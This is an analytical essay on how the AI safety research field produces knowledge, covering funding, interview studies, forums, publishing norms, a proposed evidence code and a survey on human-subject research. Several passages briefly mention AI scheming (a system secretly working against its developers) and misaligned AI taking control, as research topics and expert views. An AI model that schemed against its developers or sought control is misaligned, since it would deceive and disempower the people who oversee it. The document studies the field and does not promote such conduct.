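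A funder could influence research even if its acceptance rates were equal, because people may change their plans before applying. A political scientist who hears that a funder likes technical evaluations might propose one, or might never apply. Detecting this would require following researchers over time and comparing their topics before and after a grant with those of similar researchers funded elsewhere.

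Interpretability would be a good subject for such a study. Transformer quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, attributing the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. But AE Studio's respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations in 2024, so the grantmakers may have been following researchers' preferences. The study could check whether grants for interpretability increased before researchers began moving into the subject, which would make Hendrycks's explanation more plausible, or afterwards, in which case the funders probably responded to the researchers.

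The Long-Term Future Fund's grants would be a practical place to start. The fund ran for nine years, and EA Funds keeps a public database of grants, though it omits some for privacy. Two people could independently classify each recipient by degree and employer and each project by topic, then compare the early years with the later ones. Classifying about 820 grants would be less work than reading 2,806 articles, as ETO's staff did to train their classifier.

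## Ethnographic and interview accounts of how the field produces knowledge

Two AI safety researchers can have the same degree, employer and funder and still disagree about what makes a claim believable. One might accept a long chain of reasoning about superintelligence, while the other wants to see an experiment. Grant records and most surveys don't capture this difference. Researchers studying a community find it by reading what its members write, interviewing them or spending time among them.

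These accounts give reasonable support to the complaint that the AI safety field is insular. The idea that its members all think alike has less support, because experts disagreed on many important questions when McLean interviewed them one at a time.

### Epistemic cultures and epistemic communities

Karin Knorr Cetina developed the idea of an epistemic culture in the 1990s to describe the shared practices by which a community produces and certifies knowledge. She observed laboratories in high-energy physics and molecular biology and found that the two sciences differed in their tools, styles of reasoning and ways of establishing evidence. On this view, fields do not all follow a single scientific method.

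An epistemic community, a term associated with the political scientist Peter Haas, is a network of professionals with recognised expertise on a particular issue. Its members can come from different professions, but they share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, practices for dealing with it, and standards for judging claims.

The main difference is that an epistemic community requires agreement about the problem and an epistemic culture does not. Two physicists who work on the same detector share a culture even if they support rival theories. A chemist and a diplomat who want to ban the same pollutant for the same reasons could belong to one epistemic community, although their daily work has almost nothing in common.

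AI safety could therefore have one culture and several communities. Suppose everyone in the field posts on the same forum and attaches probabilities to their predictions, but half think the main danger is an AI system that seizes power and the other half think it is a terrorist who uses AI. The two groups would argue in the same style but recommend different policies.

In their 2024 article on the field's epistemic culture, Ahmed and colleagues define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. This definition is looser than Haas's because it doesn't mention shared beliefs about causes, which safety researchers seem to disagree about most.

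### Four sites and how they work

Ahmed and colleagues asked how the "AI safety epistemic community" develops and maintains itself. According to the abstract, reprinted by Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP) for a talk by Ahmed, they analysed four sites: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that community-building and knowledge production reinforce each other.

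Ahmed explained the study's origins in a podcast, Hendrix's *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024). As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had noticed a close-knit but not mainstream group with these ideas at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began funding such work through the FTX Future Fund, and Ahmed wanted to know how the money would affect a group already well placed to have influence. The fund dissolved when FTX went bankrupt that year, but the community kept growing.

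Ahmed and colleagues open their article with a hypothetical computer science student who is interested in ethics. The student joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on online forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models. In the evenings, the student returns to the forums that first convinced them the problem matters, now to read safety papers on how to solve it. Ahmed and colleagues say this story approximates a real path into the field, but they don't estimate how many people have followed it.

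Forums also decide who counts as a contributor. According to Transformer, the Alignment Forum admits people who have earned "significant trust" from existing members, for example by first posting good work on LessWrong, and its moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. The forum's members judge a person, whereas journal reviewers usually judge one paper at a time, and someone who writes in an unfamiliar style may find it hard to get started.

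Forecasting turns opinions into numbers that other people can quote, and the numbers depend heavily on who makes the forecast. McLean lists three median forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI: 2047 from a survey of 1,714 machine learning researchers, 2031 from 154 forecasters on the website Metaculus, and 2032 from 313 people on the prediction market Manifold. The questions may have defined human-level AI differently, and all three figures are now at least two years old. But an advocate in early 2024 could have made human-level AI seem about 16 years closer or further away by choosing which figure to cite. Such numbers also reach politicians. Hendrix mentions that Senator Chuck Schumer went round the room at an AI forum asking participants for their probability of doom.

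Research papers can reinforce a community's views if the same people write, read and cite them. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who made this complaint about studies of scheming, where an AI system secretly works against its developers. They noted that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who had already argued that superintelligence could be near, and warned that such authors may read too much into a model's behaviour. They cited research on language in apes some fifty years ago, where they think enthusiasm led scientists astray. They still took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted more rigorous studies of it.

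Prize competitions reward arguments most directly, because the sponsor chooses the question, the judges and the amount. Suppose a foundation offers $50,000 for the best essay on how likely advanced AI is to seek power. A philosopher who thinks the question is confused can enter, but has to persuade judges who thought it worth asking. Someone who studies bias in hiring has no reason to enter. A sponsor could also use a prize to widen the debate, for example by paying for the best criticism of its own views.

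### Public writing or fieldwork?

Knorr Cetina developed her idea by watching scientists at work, but Ahmed and colleagues do not seem to have done similar fieldwork. In the abstract and introduction, they describe their study as an analysis of the community's "landscape" and mention neither interviews nor fieldwork. All four sites leave public records, such as forum posts, forecasts and prize announcements. Ahmed also told Hendrix that the work was "almost like writing a contemporary history". It is probably best to treat the study as an analysis of mostly public material by people who had also met members of the community.

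Because the study uses public writing, it is good evidence of the arguments people are willing to make under their own names or pseudonyms. It is weaker evidence of what they believe, and it provides little information about people who read the forums but never post. McLean interviewed experts partly because many of their ideas exist only in their heads and in lunchtime conversations.

The article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue of First Monday edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Burrell told Hendrix that the issue brought together papers about power that had been hard to publish elsewhere, and that the contributors peer-reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had objected to some of the papers as too negative or too general about people, and that the editors wanted a more supportive process. The reviewers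 were also a small group with a common outlook, which is a little awkward for a collection that criticises insularity, though it does not make the findings wrong.

### The claim of one coherent community

Ahmed and colleagues argue that the overlapping groups drawn to effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk now form one coherent epistemic community. They ask how this community sustains itself, which already assumes that it exists. They also chose sites where people interested in these ideas gather, so finding shared ideas there is not surprising.

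Suppose 1,000 people work on AI safety under a broad definition, and 300 of them use the forums, follow the forecasts and enter the competitions. A study of those 300 would find a fairly coherent community whether the other 700 agreed with them or had never heard of them. A fairer test would choose people by their work, for example by sampling researchers who have published safety papers, and ask what they believe and where they learned it.

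Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge parallel communities, including AI ethics, but do not explore them in depth because they want to describe one community in detail. Their study therefore cannot measure the breadth of the whole field, and they do not claim that it does. It describes how a narrow part of the field could reproduce itself, but does not prove that AI safety as a whole is narrow.

Even within that part, people can belong to the community without sharing all its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix about meeting people who wore effective altruism merchandise and said they liked the community but did not agree with all the ideas. Some computer science professors used money from the Future Fund to get out of teaching for a semester, and thought of it as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. In a funding database, these professors would look like members of the community.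 Depending on whether they count as members, the community is either less coherent than the article suggests or smaller than its funding implies.

### McLean's 17 interviews

McLean interviewed 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. (They are a different group from the 17 people whom Bo and colleagues interviewed about research with human participants.) McLean started each semi-structured interview from a standard list of questions but let the conversation develop. The main questions were what the first human-level AI would look like, whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, what the safety community might do to prevent one, which research directions were most useful, and what mistakes the community had made.

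On several subjects, respondents took opposite sides:

| View | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble today's language models | 7 | 4 |
| Progress will become extremely fast once AI can do AI research | 4 | 1 |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI system is a realistic threat | 7 | 2 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Mechanistic interpretability is among the most useful research | 6 | 2 |
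| The world should slow AI development in some way | 3 | 1 |
| Campaigning for a pause is a good idea | 1 | 3 |

The rows do not add up to 17 because not every subject came up in every interview. McLean warns that if seven people held a view, the other ten did not necessarily reject it. The wording matters in the last two rows, where more people favoured slowing AI down than opposed it, but more opposed campaigns for a pause than supported them. These positions are compatible because regulation can slow development without a pause.

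Also, only nine people took a clear position on takeover, and seven of them (78%) found it realistic. Even if these nine had been a random sample of the field, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 94%.

The respondents disagreed about causes. Alex Turner argued that language models have turned out to be good at understanding what people mean, and that if an AI system ever takes over, it will be because a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and was more worried about permanent extreme inequality, which she put at around 5%. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, feared that people would put AI systems into banks and courts before the systems could follow social and legal rules, and that people would then lose trust in those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run.

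All of these could count as existential catastrophes, since most respondents used a definition that covers any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, with or without extinction. If a survey's only question were whether AI poses an existential risk, Belrose and someone who expects a takeover might both say yes, although they would want quite different policies. Belrose supports open-source AI as a way to spread power, while someone who fears misuse might want to restrict it.

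These 17 people would not fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community very well, since it requires shared beliefs about causes. They might still qualify under the looser definition that Ahmed and colleagues use, because they shared a concern about catastrophe and many reference points.

### Criticism from inside

Nine of the 17 respondents thought the field had relied too much on the theoretical arguments in Yudkowsky's early essays and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the texts that critics describe as the source of the field's narrowness. Jamie Bernardi, for example, said that the older picture of an agent reasoning its way to general intelligence from first principles had not come true, and that current systems get most of their ability from huge amounts of training data.

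Evan Hubinger defended the early theoretical research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Hubinger argued that theory was the best available option when MIRI did much of this work, because nobody had capable general-purpose models to experiment on. Hubinger now thinks the best work is all empirical. Other respondents also tended to be happier with the amount of empirical work in current research than in past research.

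These recollections suggest that the field's methods have changed, but they may not have become more diverse. A field that moves from 80% theory and 20% experiments to the reverse has the same Gini-Simpson index, 0.32, before and after. The interviews don't show whether experiments were added to the older methods or largely replaced them.

Eight respondents called the community too insular, as did some of AE Studio's survey respondents, but the eight meant different things by it. Two thought safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, although safety and ethics researchers both want independent audits and more testing. Two wanted more contact with universities, and two said that people trained in computer science and mathematics undervalue other disciplines. The other two disliked the jargon, which can put off newcomers. A reader who replied to Transformer's article on insularity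 said that researchers who mostly address one another never learn to explain their work to the public.

Hadfield's example shows a mistake that technical researchers might make without contact with other disciplines. Some of them assume that everyone could agree on a set of "human values", while many social scientists would say that norms emerge from people's interactions and keep changing. A sign telling people to wear a mask may stay on a wall long after everyone has stopped obeying it, but a system trained to follow written rules would treat the rule as still in force.

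Four respondents worried that people in the field defer too much to a small group of leaders. McLean had asked everyone to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. This was a sensible way to learn what individuals think, but it probably brought out more disagreement than they show in ordinary decisions. An expert might privately doubt the case for a takeover and still choose projects that respected colleagues consider important.

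The way McLean chose participants could bias the results in either direction. McLean deliberately sought a range of opinions and backgrounds, which would exaggerate disagreement, but everyone approached was at least somewhat persuaded that AI is an existential risk, which would understate it. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the people most likely to defend the older arguments were missing, while several participants criticised those arguments. If three MIRI researchers had taken part and defended their approach, the criticism of theoretical arguments would have come from 9 of 20 people, which is still a substantial minority.

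McLean asked directly about mistakes, and people will usually think of some when asked, so the total amount of criticism means little. But the question didn't suggest any particular mistake, and eight of the 17 brought up insularity on their own.

### What people in Berkeley kept to themselves

*The Seeker's Game*, a collection of vignettes on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes social pressure among effective altruists in Berkeley, California, most of them involved in alignment to some extent. Its author visited in February 2023, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked informally with about 30. They then turned the notes into short stories with invented names, asked participants to correct the stories, and published them some months later.

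Several of the stories are about which ideas people take seriously. "Adrian" likes thinking about consciousness and moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts), but gets odd looks at parties for bringing them up. Adrian develops ideas through free association and parables, then rewrites them with citations and explicit arguments before posting on LessWrong, because readers might otherwise dismiss them. In this epistemic culture, Adrian can share the conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn how Adrian had reached them.

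"William" rejects the transhumanist future that others in Berkeley seem to take for granted, but says little about it, partly to avoid starting a conflict that would distract everyone from more urgent dangers. "Seyton" avoids criticising other people's alignment research because the arguments are tiring and the critic is often not anonymous. "Valentine" gets useful advice from senior researchers at an office party, which Valentine heard about only through a chance conversation.

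These stories help explain why public writing and private interviews can give such different impressions. If people like William and Seyton keep quiet, the forums will look more uniform than the community is. However, unvoiced opinions do little to correct anyone's mistakes, so a community could have a wide range of private beliefs and still get few of the benefits of diversity.

The evidence is thin, though. The 23 vignettes are based on only about ten people, so several characters may be based on the same person. The author asked participants about opinions they had difficulty voicing, which encourages stories of self-censorship, and chose some vignettes because they were surprising. The author does not know how representative the vignettes are.

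By the time of publication, participants had strengthened their endorsement of three vignettes, left it unchanged for 11, weakened it for six and withdrawn it for three. The doubts were concentrated in the vignettes about self-censorship at work, which matter most for how the field produces knowledge. Participants had weakened or withdrawn their endorsement of all of these except the one about "Cato", who keeps half-formed ideas private because others are quick to tear them down.

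Some of the pressure may be specific to the Bay Area. One commenter, who had stayed there for up to six weeks at a time, estimated that more than a quarter of the people at almost every social event worked in the commenter's office. The commenter had not experienced this when doing similar work in Boston, Oxford or Washington. A study of Berkeley could therefore make the whole field look more closed than it is.

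### Reporting and fieldwork since 2024

The journalist Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, for about an hour each, and described the results to 80,000 Hours. Some of the researchers were her friends or acquaintances, and others were strangers. Qureshi, who hosted the conversation, dates the recording to 4 June 2026, much later than McLean's interviews.

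Sun found that the researchers held a wide range of political views and beliefs about AI but nearly agreed on some points. When asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most said they had no idea, because they expected AI to displace many jobs. Libertarians and leftists gave much the same answer. So a group can differ widely in its values and still agree on a forecast. McLean found the reverse among people who shared a concern about catastrophe but disagreed about how it might happen.

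Sun's account is mostly about people who build AI, only some of whom work on safety. It draws on off-the-record interviews, which readers cannot check, and Sun did not say how many there were. Sun thinks technical safety research has money, professional support and the respect of prominent scientists, while people who take AI risk seriously and work in journalism or policy have much less support and often face ridicule from their colleagues. If that is right, the field could expand into new subjects and still struggle to keep people in them.

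Anthropologists have begun longer studies. In *Encoding the Future* (Kaplan, 2024), a research project at Yale, Spencer Kaplan proposed to study AI researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area, at work and outside it, through participant observation, interviews and media analysis. The project focuses on two imagined futures, one where humanity flourishes because of AI and one where AI destroys civilisation. NYU's Institute for Public Knowledge reports that Kaplan's dissertation draws on this fieldwork and examines how researchers use techniques from the human sciences and worker management to study systems they describe as beyond their understanding. This would be closer to Knorr Cetina's approach than any of the accounts above, because it looks at the research work itself. However, Kaplan's subjects are machine learning researchers in general, so the results may not distinguish safety researchers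 from their colleagues.

Ahmed's talk at Princeton CITP included work in progress with the same colleagues on the working practices of alignment researchers. The UCLA Bedari Kindness Institute describes a related project, a planned anthropology dissertation on how effective altruists in the United States, the Netherlands and elsewhere combine rationality with compassion, and how such worldviews become established. The dissertation is about the effective altruism movement and its donors, many of whom have nothing to do with AI.

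*From Paperclips to Bombs* studies how people on LessWrong describe the risks of AI, and its design can measure change in a way that interviews from a single year cannot. It uses close reading to identify how members frame the risks, then computer-assisted classification to track how these framings shift. A shift in framing would be a change in topics, though, and not necessarily in people.

### Publishing outside peer review

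Transformer's article on insularity describes how safety researchers came to share much of their work without academic review. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, reported in 2023 that researchers outside universities usually gave three reasons for not publishing at mainstream machine learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy.

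If researchers don't know how to write for an academic audience, training could fix that. The belief that everyone worth reaching is already a colleague is closer to what critics mean by insularity. It is also hard to correct from inside the field, because people who never hear from outsiders can't learn what those outsiders would have noticed. Some natural language processing researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the mainstream literature and rediscover existing methods.

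Defenders argue that speed and trust matter a lot in a fast-moving field. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen people for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone familiar than to vet a stranger. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum also host quick, detailed discussions that are rare in journals. Peer review in computer science has serious problems too, including overworked reviewers who delegate reviews to ChatGPT.

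These arguments are fairly convincing about speed but less so about trust. A researcher can post a paper online within days and still ask a stranger to criticise it. Choosing familiar colleagues saves time on each decision, but a team that always does this will keep working with the same people. The loss is hard to see because nobody observes the work that the rejected strangers would have done.

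Publishing before peer review is common across machine learning, not only in safety. Most researchers now post preprints, and colleagues have often read an important paper before the conference. Safety seems more distinctive in where its work is discussed. Forum posts mainly attract comments from people who already read the forum, whereas anyone in machine learning can criticize a preprint on a general server.

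Some of the narrowing also comes from companies. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff scrutinized papers before release, and that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look. This discouraged people from starting projects they might not be able to publish. A former researcher there also said that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. These are anonymous accounts of one company, but they point to a cause of narrowness that has little to do with Bostrom, Yudkowsky or effective altruism, and that would remain if the field's philanthropic funders were replaced.

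### A proposed code of evidence

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes a code of eight principles to address weaknesses in how the field checks its claims. Navaie starts from the difference between showing that a system can do something and showing that it will never do something. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most AI products, but the remaining 0.1% could include a catastrophic failure. Navaie therefore argues that safety claims should face stronger tests than ordinary results, and that the more harm a mistake could cause, the stronger the evidence should be.

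The code includes a scoring guide for journals, funders and laboratories, and levels of disclosure for findings that would be dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish in full. This would address a complaint by Ajeya Cotra, one of McLean's respondents, that some safety researchers have been too secretive about their results. The code is meant to let other people inspect and challenge the evidence. Navaie does not claim that following it makes an AI system safe.

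To see how common good practice already is, Navaie checked ten alignment papers for five features:

| Feature | Papers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reports worst-case or adversarial results | 4 | 17–69% |
| Meets the standard for transparency and disclosure | 1 | 2–40% |
| Cites independent verification of its central claim | 0 | 0–28% |
| Discusses remaining risk or uncertainty | 9 | 60–98% |
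| Meets the standard for complete reporting | 1 | 2–40% |

Navaie puts most weight on the absence of independent verification. When none of $n$ papers has a feature, the upper end of this kind of interval is

$$\frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With none of the ten papers having the feature, the upper end of the confidence interval is $3.84 / 13.84$, or about 28%. Navaie concludes that the practice cannot be common in alignment research. The full study will cover at least 30 papers, and if none of 30 had the feature, the upper end would fall to about 11%.

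However, the measure makes a low score almost inevitable. A paper counts only if it cites a replication, an outside audit or an external test of its own central claim. Other teams usually replicate a result after it has been published, so the original paper can't cite those replications. Searching the later literature for attempts to reproduce papers from a few years ago would be more informative. The pilot also has no comparison group. Machine learning papers outside safety rarely cite replications of themselves either, so the result does not show that safety researchers check one another's work less than other machine learning researchers do.

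One person coded all ten papers, which came from only four technical areas: training on human feedback, tests of model safety, mechanistic interpretability and robustness. None was about governance or the conceptual foundations of alignment. This matters for pluralism because a common standard of evidence would suit some kinds of work better than others. Independent teams can't rerun a legal analysis or an interview with a nurse the way they can rerun an experiment on a language model. If funders scored every proposal against a code designed for experiments, they might improve the field's technical research but make it harder for lawyers and anthropologists to get support.

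## A 2026 survey on the standing of research with human participants

Whether lawyers and anthropologists can influence AI safety depends partly on whether other researchers accept their kind of evidence. A discipline is present in a field when its members work there and use its methods, and it is accepted when other researchers treat its results as a reason to change their minds. Psychology is present but not accepted at a laboratory that hires a psychologist and ignores their findings.

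*Studying People to Study AI*, by Bo and colleagues, surveyed researchers about how accepted human-subject research is in AI safety. This research collects data directly from people through interviews, surveys or behavioural experiments. Degrees, grants and reference lists mostly measure which kinds of work are present in the field rather than how accepted they are.

People inside AI safety have argued for research with human participants for years. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) discussed "debate", a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if people are good enough judges, because a biased judge could reward a convincing falsehood. The article proposed experiments in which people would take the place of the AI systems, and called for social scientists to help design them. This acceptance was limited, since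 the experiments would test ideas that came from machine learning.

### Who took part

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly through IASEAI's 2026 conference and their own professional networks. Their boundary takes in both AI safety and AI ethics, and respondents chose one of four primary areas:

| Group | Examples of work | Survey respondents |
|---|---|---|
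| Technical | Alignment, interpretability, model evaluation | 32 |
| Sociotechnical | Psychology, human-computer interaction, empirical work on fairness | 26 |
| Governance | Policy, law, economics | 25 |
| Normative | Philosophy, ethical theory | 10 |

The groups overlap because 77 of the 93 identified with more than one area. Bo and colleagues left the normative group out of many of their statistical tests because it was small.

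### What researchers do and what they would like to do

Respondents used five-point scales, coded from 0 to 4, to rate how often they did human-subject research and how much they would want to include it in their work. Sociotechnical researchers scored higher than technical and governance researchers on both questions.

Bo and colleagues report these differences as $Z$ values. A $Z$ value is the difference between two groups' average ranks divided by the standard error of that difference. Dividing $Z$ by the square root of the number of people compared gives a rough effect size, $r$. By convention, an $r$ of 0.3 is a medium effect and 0.5 a large one.

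| Sociotechnical researchers compared with | Practice | Aspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | $Z = 4.19$, $p < .001$, $r \approx 0.55$ | $Z = 2.69$, $p = .007$, $r \approx 0.35$ |
| Governance researchers | $Z = 2.67$, $p = .007$, $r \approx 0.37$ | $Z = 2.79$, $p = .005$, $r \approx 0.39$ |

The differences in practice are to be expected, since psychology and human-computer interaction are largely about studying people. But the gap between technical and sociotechnical researchers is smaller for aspiration than for practice. Apparently, some technical researchers who rarely study people would like to.

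In every group, average aspiration was higher than average practice. Bo and colleagues conclude that researchers value these methods more than they use them. This is plausible, but subtracting one score from the other is risky because the scales measure different things. The practice scale runs from "never" to "always", and the aspiration scale from "definitely not" to "definitely". A researcher who runs one user study a year, and wants to run exactly one, might answer 1 for practice and 4 for aspiration. The gap would be 3 points, although the researcher is already doing as much as they want. Respondents can also say yes to more research without giving up the other work it would displace.

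Respondents were more interested in field studies than in laboratory studies ($W = 207$, $p < .001$). Bo and colleagues found no significant preference between quantitative and qualitative research, which is some evidence that respondents are not generally hostile to interviews. Individual respondents could still have strong preferences that cancel out in the average.

### Four risks and the methods for studying them

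Bo and colleagues measured how useful researchers think these methods are by asking them about four risks. Programmers could lose their skills by relying on AI assistants, and small languages could disappear because AI works best in dominant ones. Biased systems could distort decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and misaligned AI could take control from humanity or cause its extinction. Respondents rated each risk's severity and imminence, and then the usefulness of several methods for addressing it. For misaligned AI, the methods included both interpretability research and interviews with teams whose AI systems had behaved in concerning ways.

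The two risks chosen as serious (biased decisions and extinction) had an average overall risk rating of 2.97, compared with 2.27 for the other two. The groups did not differ significantly in these ratings ($H = 5.00$, $p = .172$), which is surprising if one expects safety researchers to worry about extinction and ethics researchers to worry about bias. But each group had only 10 to 32 people, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

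The survey measured imminence by asking how likely it was that each risk had already appeared. Governance researchers gave higher ratings, averaging 2.58, compared with 2.02 for technical and 2.12 for sociotechnical researchers. Extinction averaged 1.26, but this is not a forecast of when it might happen. People who rated it above zero were presumably thinking of early signs of misalignment.

Bo and colleagues then subtracted the rated usefulness of non-human methods, such as automated benchmarks, from that of human methods, such as testing a change with users. They modelled the difference as

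$$0.74 - 0.38\,L - 0.33\,F - 0.32\,T - 0.24\,G$$

Here $L$ is 1 for a low-risk scenario, $F$ is 1 for a future one, $T$ is 1 for a technical researcher and $G$ is 1 for a governance researcher. Each is 0 otherwise. The technical effect is statistically significant ($p = .017$) and the governance effect is not ($p = .084$). The model implies the following average preferences for human methods:

| Scenario | Imminence rating | Sociotechnical | Technical | Governance |
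|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions | 3.07 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Human extinction | 1.26 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Loss of programming skills | 2.66 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Loss of languages | 1.94 | 0.03 | −0.29 | −0.21 |

Technical researchers valued human methods less than sociotechnical researchers did, but did not reject them. In the model, technical researchers preferred human methods for biased decisions, were close to neutral about extinction and programming skills, and preferred non-human methods only for the loss of languages. The groups differed by 0.32, which is 8% of the scale's length and about as large as the effect of changing the scenario from current to future.

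The results also depend on which methods the survey offered. A technical researcher may be right that interpretability will do more to prevent extinction than interviews with deployment teams, but might still prefer interviews for studying emotional reliance on chatbots.

### Collaboration across disciplines

Technical researchers also reported the least collaboration across disciplines. They reported significantly less than both sociotechnical researchers ($Z = -3.57$, $p = .001$) and governance researchers ($Z = -3.45$, $p = .001$), with an $r$ of about 0.46 in each comparison. This effect is larger than the difference in how the groups valued human methods might suggest. The lower collaboration is also consistent with the partial separation between fields in Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship data.

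Some of the difference in reported collaboration could come from the sizes of the groups. If a field had 700 technical researchers and 300 others, and 600 pairs of collaborators with one person from each group, the technical researchers would average 0.9 collaborators in the other group and the others would average 2.0. The technical researchers would report less collaboration across disciplines even if they were just as willing to work with outsiders. A more practical difficulty, according to one normative researcher, is that people interested in human-centred AI do not know how to find the experts.

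### Missing resources and doubts about evidence

Bo and colleagues separate two obstacles to human-subject research. Researchers may lack the time, money or contacts to do it, or they may doubt that it produces valid evidence. The survey asked how much each of twelve barriers had affected respondents' own ability to do such research, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal):

| Barrier | Average rating |
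|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators or advisers | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about how to do such studies | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing datasets | 1.3 |
| Preference to leave such studies to other disciplines | 1.3 |
| Doubts that the methods fit the research goal | 1.3 |
| Doubts about robustness or usefulness | 1.2 |
| Acceptance at usual publication venues | 1.0 |
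| Ethics and policy compliance | 1.0 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 |

The four highest-rated barriers are all shortages of time, money or people. One technical researcher had fully planned a neuroscience study of how people interact with AI, but lost a major grant and could not pay the estimated cost of $300,000. A sociotechnical researcher said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000. This comparison is extreme, since many surveys cost far less than a neuroscience study, but it helps explain why a researcher who values human evidence might still choose a benchmark.

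Lack of time and difficulty recruiting participants are often related. One interviewee had to recruit several times after scammers answered a call for people with specific qualifications. Others struggled to reach doctors or patients. A governance researcher estimated that a field study might take ten times as long for a smaller sample, because researchers must build partnerships first.

Shortages of time, funding and participants did not differ significantly between disciplines, so they don't explain why technical researchers value human-subject research less. They may explain why researchers in general do less of it than they would like.

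The groups differed most in their uncertainty about how to do the studies and their preference for existing datasets. Technical and governance researchers both averaged 1.9 for uncertainty, compared with 0.9 for sociotechnical researchers. For preferring existing datasets, technical researchers averaged 1.7, governance researchers 1.8 and sociotechnical researchers 0.7. Technical researchers also had more trouble with ethics compliance, averaging 1.6 compared with 0.7 for sociotechnical researchers.

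Technical and sociotechnical researchers showed no such gap when asked directly whether human studies are robust and useful. Both groups averaged 1.1. Both also averaged 0.9 on worries about acceptance at publication venues. These results fit poorly with the idea that technical researchers neglect human studies mainly because they reject the evidence. Lack of training seems at least as important, and would be easier to fix than a disagreement about what counts as knowledge.

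But the ratings may miss the strongest sceptics. Someone who has never wanted to interview anyone might rate every barrier zero, because none has stopped them. The interviews contain clearer examples of doubt. One technical researcher suggested that qualitative evidence might be easier to manipulate than quantitative evidence. A sociotechnical researcher complained that an obsession with scale leads people to dismiss a study of ten participants, even when careful questions would make it informative.

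Junior researchers can face both obstacles at once. One doctoral student planned to "shoehorn in" the topics they considered important while making the work look like ordinary AI research, because their adviser wanted better benchmark scores. Another researcher avoided human studies because she feared that theorists in her group would see them as "woman" research. Judged by a count of published papers, both would seem to have little interest in studying people.

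### A harm scale from 0 to 100

The main technical disagreement about evidence is over construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. For example, a multiple-choice test about moral dilemmas may have poor construct validity for good behaviour, because a system could pick the right answers and still treat people badly.

One of the technical interviewees criticised colleagues who invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the measure of "goodness". Harm scores have the same problem. In a hypothetical test, two chatbots each have 100 conversations. The first insults 50 people, and the developers score each insult as 10. The second persuades 5 people to stop taking their heart medication, and the developers score each case as 100. Both chatbots have an average harm score of 5 per conversation.

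The arithmetic is correct, but the developers chose the numbers, and nothing supports the assumption that ten insults are as bad as one patient who stops treatment. Interviews with users, follow-up of their health and advice from doctors could show that the two chatbots do very different kinds of damage. The developers should probably report these separately.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes measuring risks at three layers: what a system can do, how people interact with it, and its effects on society. For misinformation, this could mean testing whether a model writes false news stories, whether readers believe them, and whether people come to trust real news less. Unlike the first test, the second needs human participants.

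Weak construct validity is common in tests of language models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness" in alignment. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to.

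Including people can change the result of an evaluation. *ChatBench* (2025) compared AI models answering questions alone with people answering the same questions with a model's help. The two methods led to significantly different conclusions across subjects and models. A model's score when it answers alone is therefore a poor predictor of how well people will do with its help.

Human studies have validity problems too, so technical researchers' doubts about them are not always prejudice. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Almost all the studies were randomised trials comparing people who have access to a language model with people who do not. During a trial, a company may update the model, or people in the control group may use a chatbot anyway. One expert working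 on cybersecurity worried that the laboratory tasks were not realistic enough.

A trial can show how well people use a model today, but those deciding whether to release it may need to know how well people will use it after years of practice. Repeating the trial with a larger sample would measure current skill more precisely, but it would not show the effect of that practice.

### Human-washing

Bo and colleagues use "human-washing" for the superficial inclusion of human participants to make a study look valid. For example, a company could ask 20 employees whether its chatbot seems safe, then describe the chatbot as "validated with users". The employees may not resemble the users, and their impressions would provide little evidence about rare failures. Bo and colleagues worry that conferences or funders might require human-subject research before researchers know how to do it well.

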